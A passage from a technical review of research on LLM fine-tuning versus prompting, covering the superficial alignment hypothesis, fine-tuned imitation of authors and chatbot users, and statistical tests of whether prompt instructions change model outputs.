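If tuning taught only form, performance should stop improving after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it usually kept rising. They trained Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, questions that take several steps to answer, and instruction following. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

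$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where b is a constant fitted to each curve. They measured instruction following with IFEval, a test that adds verifiable constraints, such as using only lowercase letters, to ordinary requests. It followed the same pattern, though less regularly than the reasoning tasks.

In mathematics and multi-step questions, about 100 training examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. Raghavendra and colleagues also compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the LIMA model's responses in 84.4% of comparisons.

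This casts doubt on part of LIMA's evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that a smaller model did not improve when trained on 16 times as much data, but they measured improvement with helpfulness scores from ChatGPT. A judge that gives chatty answers higher scores may miss further gains once the model has learned that style.

A small share of the data can still produce most of the benefit. When *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained Qwen-3-8B to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information, a quarter of the data produced most of the gain. This is consistent with a power law: if b were 5, a quarter of the data would give 76% of the final score, and doubling the data after that would still raise the score by 15%.

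### The hypothesis as task complexity

The disagreement is partly about words, because the original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies showed superficial methods working to some extent, without establishing how much of alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ. If the program can also use a model with weights θ, the complexity is

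$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where P is now a program and P_θ is that program with access to the model. The hypothesis then says that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

A program here is a script plus the prompt, training examples or adapter weights it adds to the model. The rank-8 adapter described earlier, with about 65,000 numbers of 16 bits each, would add roughly a million bits. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many and recorded the best score at each length. Their figures are upper bounds on the length needed to reach a given score, since a shorter program may exist.

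With its best program, which was about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) long, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B met 68.5% of the constraints on IFEval. Pretraining had used about 24 terabytes of text. After post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), the same model already performed well with a short prompt, so programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining makes possible.

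The instruction-following result needs some care because the post-training data for Olmo 3 included tasks like those in IFEval. The scores also don't measure the quality of the text. Even a model with random weights reached 26.6% after adaptation, presumably because nonsensical text can still meet constraints such as avoiding commas.

The definition explains how both sides could be right about data. A short program may reach a good score, while the last few points require far more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, and it is convincing, but it makes the hypothesis weaker. The hypothesis no longer implies that tuning teaches only form, since a short program could also change an answer's substance. It also doesn't specify how short the program or how high the score must be to count as evidence.

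For a developer, the main drawback is that the measure ignores what it takes to find the program. The longest programs in the study were adapters, each trained on the full dataset for its task. For IFEval that meant 37,000 examples, so an adapter of only a few megabytes may still need a lot of training data.

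## The view that some behaviour has to be learned from examples

If tuning mostly sets the form of answers, everyone who uses an assistant gets much the same form: complete, polite, well organised and free of typing errors. Most users want that form, but it hinders a model that has to write like somebody else.

On the third view, an instruction can't always undo this, because some targets are easy to show but hard to describe. A reader who knows Marilynne Robinson's novels can recognise a page from one, and someone who works in customer support can often tell a real complaint from an invented one. But neither could write rules that would let a stranger produce a convincing page or complaint.

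A prompt can also contain examples, so the view has to be that a model needs training on them. The best evidence comes from imitation of famous authors and of ordinary people talking to a chatbot.

### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The human excerpts came from 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, who earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers, which contained 20 passages by the author being imitated, a description of that author's style prepared by literature PhD students, and a summary of what the excerpt should include.

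For each of 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on that author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They left the passage that the writers and models later had to imitate out of the training data.

Readers then compared unlabelled pairs of excerpts, one by a human writer and one by a model. They judged quality by picking the better-written excerpt, and style by reading the author's original passage and picking the excerpt closer to it. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 university-educated people. The two groups made 10,920 judgements in all.

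Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader picks the human one. Since readers had to pick one of the two, a probability p of picking the AI excerpt gives

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2}$$

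An odds ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio here is the square of the odds of picking the AI excerpt, so large values seem more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers pick the AI excerpt 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and the odds for the human excerpt are about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 8.

| Readers and criterion | Odds ratio, prompted AI | AI text picked | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | AI text picked |
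|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% |
| Trained, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% |
| General, style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |
| General, quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and the percentages for prompted text follow from the formula. Trained readers clearly preferred human writing to prompted AI text, but preferred the AI text after fine-tuning. This reversal is much stronger for style than for quality, where the interval begins not far above 1. General readers saw no difference in style between human and prompted AI text, and they already preferred the AI's writing before fine-tuning.

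The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.41 and 0.67, compared with 0.08 to 0.26 for general readers. One general reader's verdict on a pair is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, looked at the reasons readers gave. Trained readers wrote about the narrator's point of view, particular images, and sentences that explained too much. General readers mostly rewarded text that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also decided each pair by majority vote, which makes the figures more lopsided. Trained readers preferred the human text on quality in 82.7% of pairs when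 the AI was only prompted, and the AI text in 62.2% after fine-tuning. These judgements come from the same experiment, so this isn't a replication.

Fine-tuning also made the AI text much harder for software to detect. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers tended to reject prompted excerpts with high detector scores. When Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect, and three measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter. Most of the effect remains unexplained, as one would expect if the fault is hard to describe, so adding "avoid clichés" to the prompt could leave most of the problem in place.

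The median cost was $81 per author, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for that much text, although the AI text would still need a lot of editing to become a book. The team had only two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, but the amount of training text made almost no difference to readers' preferences.

### How far the style result goes

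The prompted models failed to satisfy trained readers even with 20 examples and an expert description, which is good evidence for the third view. It is weaker evidence about what prompting can do today, because all three models date from 2024 and later models may imitate style better.

The experiment also compared prompted and fine-tuned excerpts with human writing but not with each other, so the conclusion that readers would prefer the fine-tuned text is an inference. It is probably right for trained readers, because the shift was so large, but it is less certain for general readers judging quality, for whom the shift was from 57% to 70%.

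The conditions also differ in size, as the prompted results cover 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned results cover 30 authors and GPT-4o alone. The choice of authors can't explain the result, because Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the conditions author by author. Fine-tuning raised the share of readers who picked the AI text for 29 of the 30 authors on style and 24 on quality, with median gains of 34.2 and 13.4 percentage points. Other models might have gained more or less than GPT-4o.

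The small number of fine-tuned excerpts is a bigger concern. There were only 30, each paired with three human ones. The main confidence intervals account for each reader judging many pairs, but not for the chance that some excerpts were unusually good or bad.

The team also regenerated any fine-tuned excerpt that left out part of the required content or copied the author's words. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned output, but they describe no such step for the prompted text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning on books can revive text memorised in pretraining, so part of the stylistic gain could be recall.

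Finally, fine-tuning gave the model, on average, 583 times as many tokens of each author's work as prompting did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that good prose depends on sentence-by-sentence choices that nobody can specify in a prompt. That may be true, but they didn't test a longer prompt, which could include a whole novel if the model accepts very long inputs.

Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, did compare the two methods directly, on much shorter texts. They had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write titles for researchers' papers and scored each title from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the real one. Prompting with five examples of the researcher's writing scored 0.372, and fine-tuning on that researcher's earlier titles scored 0.461. Fine-tuning also scored higher on average when they added news headlines and tweets. Word overlap is a crude measure of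 style, though, and a title leaves little room for style.

Their own method is more relevant to this question because it doesn't change the weights. It measures how far the model's predictions are from the author's words, estimates how training on those errors would change the next token, and shifts the model's output by that amount. It scored 0.440 on titles and did slightly better than fine-tuning on average. If this holds for longer texts, a model may be able to pick up a style without new weights, as long as something corrects its errors on the examples, which a prompt doesn't do explicitly.

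### Imitating the people who use assistants

Developers often test an assistant by having another model play the user, usually an ordinary assistant model told to act as a person. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with UserLM, a model they trained on what real users had typed.

UserLM started as a base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-4o summarised each user's general goal, and UserLM learned to write the user's next message from that goal and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce a special marker when the real user had stopped. The prompted models were told to reveal information gradually, keep messages short and make occasional typing errors. The team chose the best of several prompts.

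| Measure (%) | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal (lower is better) | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Pangram's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the role of a user | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
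| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests another | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The test of staying in role shows how strongly assistant training can affect a model that is playing a user. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user who wanted help would not have an answer to give. When GPT-4o played the user, it went back to acting as an assistant and tried to answer about 61% of the time.

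Larger assistants weren't reliably better at playing users. GPT-4o beat its smaller version on only two of the six measures. Naous and colleagues also measured perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token), which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On real users' messages from a different collection, UserLM scored 7.4 and an instruction-tuned Llama 3 of the same size scored 36.3. A user model they trained from an instruction-tuned version made worse predictions than one trained from a base model.

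GPT-4o's average score as an assistant on mathematics and coding tasks was 74.6% when another GPT-4o simulated the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. The lower score isn't necessarily the more accurate one, because some of the assistant's failures were probably the simulator's fault. UserLM conveyed about 76% of the necessary information, against 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands that weren't in the original task.

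### UserLM-2.0 and larger prompted models

A year after UserLM, *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, October 2026) presented a successor that deals with this weakness. The team trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on real users' messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the whole goal, ending at the right time and sounding like a person. The reward for sounding like a person came from a small detector trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones. The team retrained the detector every 25 steps to keep up with the simulator.

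A simulated conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, avoided basic errors such as copying out the goal, and went undetected by at least one of three detectors.

| Simulator (%) | Goal conveyed | Free of basic errors | Fooled a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 85.1 | 98.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 86.1 | 99.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
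| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 99.3 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 89.8 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 87.9 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

Large prompted models now convey almost as much of the goal as UserLM-2.0 and make fewer basic errors, but they still don't sound like users. They come closest on the simplest tasks. When the goal had only one part, a detector classified GPT-5.6-Sol as human 36% of the time, compared with 95% for UserLM-2.0. With seven parts, GPT-5.6-Sol's rate was 3%. Prompted models also revealed too much at once. Two of them gave 70% to 77% of the goal in the first message, while real users gave 56%.

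These figures depend heavily on detectors, which may detect differences that wouldn't change how any assistant responds. UserLM-2.0 also had an advantage because it was trained against a detector, although the final test used different ones. After reinforcement learning, it was better at evading at least one detector but easier to recognise on the strictest test, which used a detector trained on each simulator's own output. Its score on that test fell from 25.3% to 9.4%.

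An attempt to replace the detector with a description is stronger evidence for the third view. Gul and colleagues trained two versions of the simulator in which an LLM judge, working from written instructions, scored how natural the conversation was. These fooled a detector 14.0% and 24.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a version with no reward for naturalness, so rewarding what the judge scored as natural made the simulator less natural. The written instructions weren't the only problem, however, since a version trained against a detector that the team never updated did even worse (11.3%), because it learned a narrow way to fool that detector.

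The prompted models had a good hand-written prompt. The team didn't run a prompt optimiser such as GEPA with a detector as the scorer, so it isn't clear how much of the gap a better prompt could close.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured the effect on real people instead of using detectors. They made two simulators from the same instruction-tuned model, one by prompting it and one by fine-tuning it on users' messages. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant in conversation with each simulator. In a test with 283 people doing writing tasks, participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant 58.1% of the time. They preferred the one trained with the prompted simulator to the original 50.6% of the time, which is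 no better than chance.

This comparison is the fairest, since only the simulator varied. On a benchmark of real requests, the prompted simulator became more useful when the team gave it real opening messages or a range of personalities, but it remained less useful than the fine-tuned one. Using a larger model helped the fine-tuned simulator but made no significant difference to the prompted one.

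### Using a base model to simulate people

If assistant training is the obstacle, a developer could also avoid it by using a base model. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue for this. A base model has learned from text by a huge number of people, so they describe its prediction of the next message as a mixture over possible speakers:

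$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next message, and z is everything about the speaker that the text doesn't state, such as personality, mood and aims. Early in a conversation many speakers are possible, so the model's messages vary widely. As the person writes more, p(z | c) narrows and the messages start to sound like that person. On this account, instruction tuning fixes the personality in advance, so the context can no longer change it much.

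Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated messages resembles a set of real ones. Their tuned versions scored substantially lower and produced less varied messages.

In one travel-planning conversation, the user privately wants outdoor seating because of COVID. The assistant opens by asking how the user is. The real person and the base model both reply that they are fine and thank the assistant. The tuned model replies that it is in town for the day and would like recommendations for places with outdoor seating. This reply follows instructions well, since it already passes on what the model was told, but few people would answer that way.

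The comparison favours base models somewhat, because the tuned models received only a brief instruction to continue the conversation as the user. Naous and colleagues wrote a much more detailed prompt, but their prompted models also did badly. Base models also sometimes wander off the subject, and in a long conversation they may lose track of what the person wanted. To limit this, Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose one without editing it. This "tandem" kept most of the variety and matched the order of real users' questions, answers and requests better than either model alone.

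The result complicates the third view. The base models had no training on the task and were given only the earlier part of a real conversation in the prompt. Examples in a prompt may therefore work well for imitation when assistant training hasn't given the model a distinct style. If so, developers who fine-tune an assistant on real speech are partly undoing the effects of earlier training.

### What the two kinds of imitation have in common

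Imitating an author and imitating a user are unusual tasks. The target is text that people have already written, and a good output is one that a careful judge can't tell apart from it. Judging therefore required real text for comparison, so readers had the author's own passage beside them when they judged style, and the detectors were trained on real conversations. Both targets are also far from an assistant's normal style, and there was plenty of text to train on.

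In both cases, training on examples improved manner more reliably than content. The fine-tuned author models sometimes left out part of the scene, and the first UserLM conveyed less of its goal than the prompted models did. The training loss helps explain this because it gives tokens that carry essential details no more weight than any others. UserLM-2.0 conveyed its goal more completely after Gul and colleagues added a separate reward for content.

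Many developers face a different task from those in the studies of authors and simulated users. A company that wants slightly warmer support replies is asking for a small change from the assistant's usual style. It may have only 30 approved replies, and it probably cares more about correct refund terms than about whether a detector can identify the author. The studies provide little evidence about whether that company needs to train a model.

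## Does the output depend on what the instruction says?

A company that tells its support assistant to be polite will get polite replies, but it would probably have got them without the instruction. The pass rate, which is the share of constraints that the outputs meet, is the same whether or not the instruction affected the replies.

The difference matters to a developer deciding how to fix a bad output, because rewriting the prompt can only help if the model's behaviour depends on what the prompt says. To check this, an evaluator keeps the model and the input the same, changes the instruction and compares the outputs. The tests below change the instruction given to a trained model, whereas Kung and Peng changed the instructions used in training.

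### Removing the instruction

The simplest test is to run the same requests with and without the instruction. Suppose 96% of replies stay under 200 words when the prompt sets that limit, and 90% do when it doesn't. The instruction then accounts for only six of the 96 points. Such cases are probably common, since the study of underspecified prompts described earlier found that models often met unstated requirements. Constraints that the model rarely meets unprompted are therefore the most informative to test.

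If a prompt contains several constraints, an evaluator can remove them one at a time. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) does this without generating any new text. It takes a finished response and measures how much less probable each token becomes when one constraint is cut from the prompt:

$$\delta_i(t) = \log p(y_t \mid x, C, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, C \setminus \{c_i\}, y_{<t})$$

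Here x is the rest of the prompt, C is the full set of constraints, c_i is the one removed, and y_t is the token at position t. Suppose a prompt asks for prices in pounds. If the model gives "£" a probability of 0.6 with that constraint and 0.1 without it, the shift is 1.79, so the constraint had a large effect. If the probability without it is 0.58, the shift is only 0.03, because the model was almost as likely to write "£" without the constraint. A prompt with three constraints needs four scoring passes, one with all the constraints and one with each constraint removed.

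The method was designed for training, where a stronger model scores a weaker one's responses, but it also works as a test. It removes constraints from the full prompt rather than adding each to an empty one, because the effect of a constraint can depend on the others. It can miss the effect of constraints that overlap. If a prompt asks for a formal tone and no contractions, removing either may change little, because the other still rules out "don't". The evaluator would have to remove both to see the effect.

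Removing the instruction also shortens the prompt and may change its last sentence. Changes like these can affect a model's output, apart from any change in meaning.

### Comparing the change with harmless rewording

Models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that an edit should count as having an effect only if it changes outputs more than such rewording does.

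Their main example concerns a fact in the prompt, but the same reasoning applies to an instruction. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and swapped the gender. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% is not good evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the paraphrase (6.0%), but the difference of 1.4 percentage points is much smaller than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

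The rewording has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer to one question 6% of the time, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60% of the tokens. An evaluator who compares deleting a long paragraph of instructions with rewording a single word will therefore overestimate the paragraph's effect.

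Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same although the model has reacted. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities themselves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac12 \sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

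P and Q are the model's probabilities for each answer k before and after an edit. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, the result is about 0.02.

Every question i then has two divergences, one for the edit of interest and one for the rewording. The test uses the difference between them:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{JSD}(P_i, Q_i^{\text{edit}}) - \mathrm{JSD}(P_i, Q_i^{\text{reworded}})$$

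A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the mean Δ_i is above zero by more than chance would explain. Pairing helps because some questions are so close that any edit can change the answer, and the subtraction removes much of that variation.

Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that had reported that patients' gender and writing style affected medical advice. Five of 120 tests remained significant, all of them for one model's response to more colourful language. They also tried a weaker control, running the unchanged prompt several times to measure random variation. By that standard, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect, but 12 of the 14 effects disappeared when compared with rewording. Rerunning the same prompt is therefore not a sufficient control.

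The method can still detect a real effect. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the smaller Llama model's answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than rewording did. A result that isn't significant is harder to interpret, because a small test can miss a small effect, and paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning slightly, so rewording changes more answers and a real effect is harder to detect.

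A very large sample creates the opposite problem, because almost any edit to the question will produce a statistically significant difference. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was a great man. A trivial change to the question raised the share of "yes" answers from 87.0% to 94.8%, which was a highly significant difference with 168,700 responses to each version.

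Their solution is to collect many harmless rewordings and ask whether the new prompt falls outside the range they produce. If p̂_j is the share of "yes" answers for rewording j and p̂′ is the share for the new prompt, the test statistic is the distance to the nearest rewording:

$$T = \min_j |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$$

The prompt counts as different only if T is above a threshold. This version largely stopped flagging the punctuation of Fisher's initials, but it still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". But it needs a huge number of responses. One run used 26 rewordings with 192,307 responses each, which is feasible for yes/no answers but not for essays.

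### Adapting the test to free text

Yang and colleagues note that their divergence measures don't suit open-ended text. Such text has no short list of possible answers, and two responses can mean the same thing while sharing hardly any words. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares meanings instead. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If editing the prompt has an effect, the new responses should resemble the original ones less than the original ones resemble one another.

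Rewording can serve as the baseline here too:

1. For each input, prepare the original prompt, a version with the instruction removed or replaced, and a version with the instruction reworded to a similar extent.
2. Sample the same number of responses, k, from each version.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair of original responses, and of every original response with every response to the edited prompt. With k = 10, that gives 45 pairs of the first kind and 100 of the second.
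4. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
5. Do the same for the reworded prompt, subtract its result from the edited prompt's, and run the paired test across all inputs.

The subtraction matters because the distance in step 4 is above zero even when the edit does nothing, since two small samples never look exactly alike. To judge a single prompt, Rauba and colleagues shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. They tested GPT-4 by putting "Act as" and a role in front of a healthcare question. Four medical roles gave distances of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them significant. A comedian gave 0.32 and a reviewer for an AI conference gave 0.28, both significant. The role "child" gave 0.27, which was not significant, so either GPT-4 didn't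 adapt much to a role that ought to change the answer, or the test was too weak to detect the change.

The results depended on the choice of embedding model, and effects were harder to detect in long prompts. Embeddings also capture what a text is about better than how it is written. If the instruction is a word limit or a ban on exclamation marks, it makes more sense to count the words or exclamation marks.

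The output can also change in a way the instruction didn't ask for. An evaluator can check the direction of the change by giving two opposite instructions, such as asking for a text to be "more formal" and then "less formal", and checking that formality rises in one case and falls in the other. Yang and colleagues did something similar with short biographies of professors and nurses, swapping the gender in both directions. Changing a biography to describe a woman lowered the odds that Qwen3-32B would classify the person as a professor by about 40%. The shift was consistent, but it hardly ever changed the final answer.

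### Replacing the instruction with an unusual one

Replacing an instruction is most revealing when the new one conflicts with what the model usually does. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave models familiar tasks with both a standard and a non-standard instruction. The non-standard instruction was to pick a wrong answer in multiple-choice tests, to give the opposite label when classifying reviews and other short texts as positive or negative, and to return twice the correct answer in arithmetic.

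They define the failure rate as the share of questions the model got right under the standard instruction for which it gave the same right answer under the non-standard one:

$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat y^{\text{non-standard}} = y \mid \hat y^{\text{standard}} = y)$$

Here y is the correct answer and ŷ is the model's. Leaving out questions the model can't answer prevents a weak model's mistakes from being counted as following the instruction. The table gives results for one dataset of each kind, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

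| Qwen3.5 model | Reading questions: accuracy (%) | Reading questions: failure rate (%) | Film reviews: accuracy (%) | Film reviews: failure rate (%) | Arithmetic: failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 90.6 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 92.8 | 25.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 95.0 | 4.2 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

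The 2-billion-parameter model answers four in five reading questions correctly, and almost always gives the same correct answer when told to give a wrong one. Someone who tested it only with the standard instruction would conclude that it follows instructions well. The largest model nearly always changes its answer on reading questions when told to, though it fails more often than the 9-billion-parameter model on arithmetic.

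Wording matters most for mid-sized models. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings, so one wording must have worked almost every time while the other two mostly failed. An evaluator's conclusion about whether the model follows the instruction could therefore have depended on which wording they tried.

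A low failure rate doesn't prove that the model followed the instruction. In arithmetic, a model that tries to double the answer but gets it wrong isn't counted as failing, because it hasn't returned the original answer. The arithmetic figures for the two smallest models rest on very few questions, since those models could solve fewer than 10% of the 180 in the first place. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably made the unusual instructions harder to carry out. They didn't test open-ended writing or any model above 27 billion parameters, although they cite earlier work in which larger models also failed at similar tasks.

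*Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses less artificial conflicts. One example starts like the well-known puzzle about counting the chickens and rabbits in a cage, but asks only how many kinds of animal there are. A model that has seen the puzzle many times may solve the usual version instead.

A good test instruction for writing tasks asks for something people sometimes want but the model rarely does, such as replying to a complaint without apologising. If the model apologises in 95 of 100 replies without the instruction and in 90 with it, the instruction has almost no effect, even if the replies are otherwise good.

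Replacing part of a model's internal state can also show where in the model an instruction takes effect. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a keyword. In one pair, both prompts say that Jack wants to go to the park and Ben to the river, but one asks who wanted to go to the park and the other asks who wanted to go to the river. They ran one prompt and, at a chosen layer, replaced the model's internal state at the keyword with the state from the other prompt. In the early layers this often switched the answer, but after a certain layer it rarely did, presumably because the model had already used the keyword. Small Llama models clearly use the instruction in such simple cases, where the answer is one word and the model has no habit of responding differently.

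### Measuring how far the output moved, and in which direction

In most writing tasks, a model follows an instruction to some degree. A model asked to make a letter more formal may make it only slightly more formal, or may also make it longer and harder to read. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures these two kinds of error separately.

They score a text on several attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, so that the text becomes a point in space. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the text the user asked for and ẑ the model's output. The steering error is the distance between what the user asked for and what the model produced:

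$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

To split it up, write r = z* − z₀ for the requested change and e = z* − ẑ for the remaining error. The part of e that lies along r is a matter of degree, because the model changed the right attributes too much or too little:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The rest of e is at right angles to r, and consists of changes nobody asked for. Dividing it by the total distance the text moved gives the side-effect share, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality:

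$$\text{side-effect share} = \frac{\left\lVert e - \frac{e \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r \right\rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

A text scores 0.4 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The user wants to raise its formality to 0.7 without making it harder to read. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both.

- The remaining error is (0.4, 0.7) − (0.6, 0.6) = (−0.2, 0.1), so the steering error is √(0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.22.
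- Formality is 0.1 short of the requested increase of 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33.
- Reading difficulty changed by 0.2 without being asked for, and the text moved √(0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.28 in total, so the side-effect share is 0.2/0.28 ≈ 0.71.

An output at (0.4, 0.48) would have almost the same steering error, with a miscalibration of 0.73 and no side effects. The user could fix the miscalibration by asking for a much more formal text. In the original example, the same request might well make the text even harder to read.

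The side-effect share is also the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change. A share of 0.71 means the actual change was about 45 degrees away from the requested one.

Chang and colleagues tested rewriting on four attributes, each scored by a program: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They took 64 texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels, and made 32 requests for each. Every request named three of the attributes, with "slightly" or "much" to show the size of the change.

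The median steering error of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked attribute levels at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. But larger models were hardly better at leaving other attributes alone. Even the lowest median side-effect share of any model at a single attempt, from Llama 3.3 70B, was 0.718.

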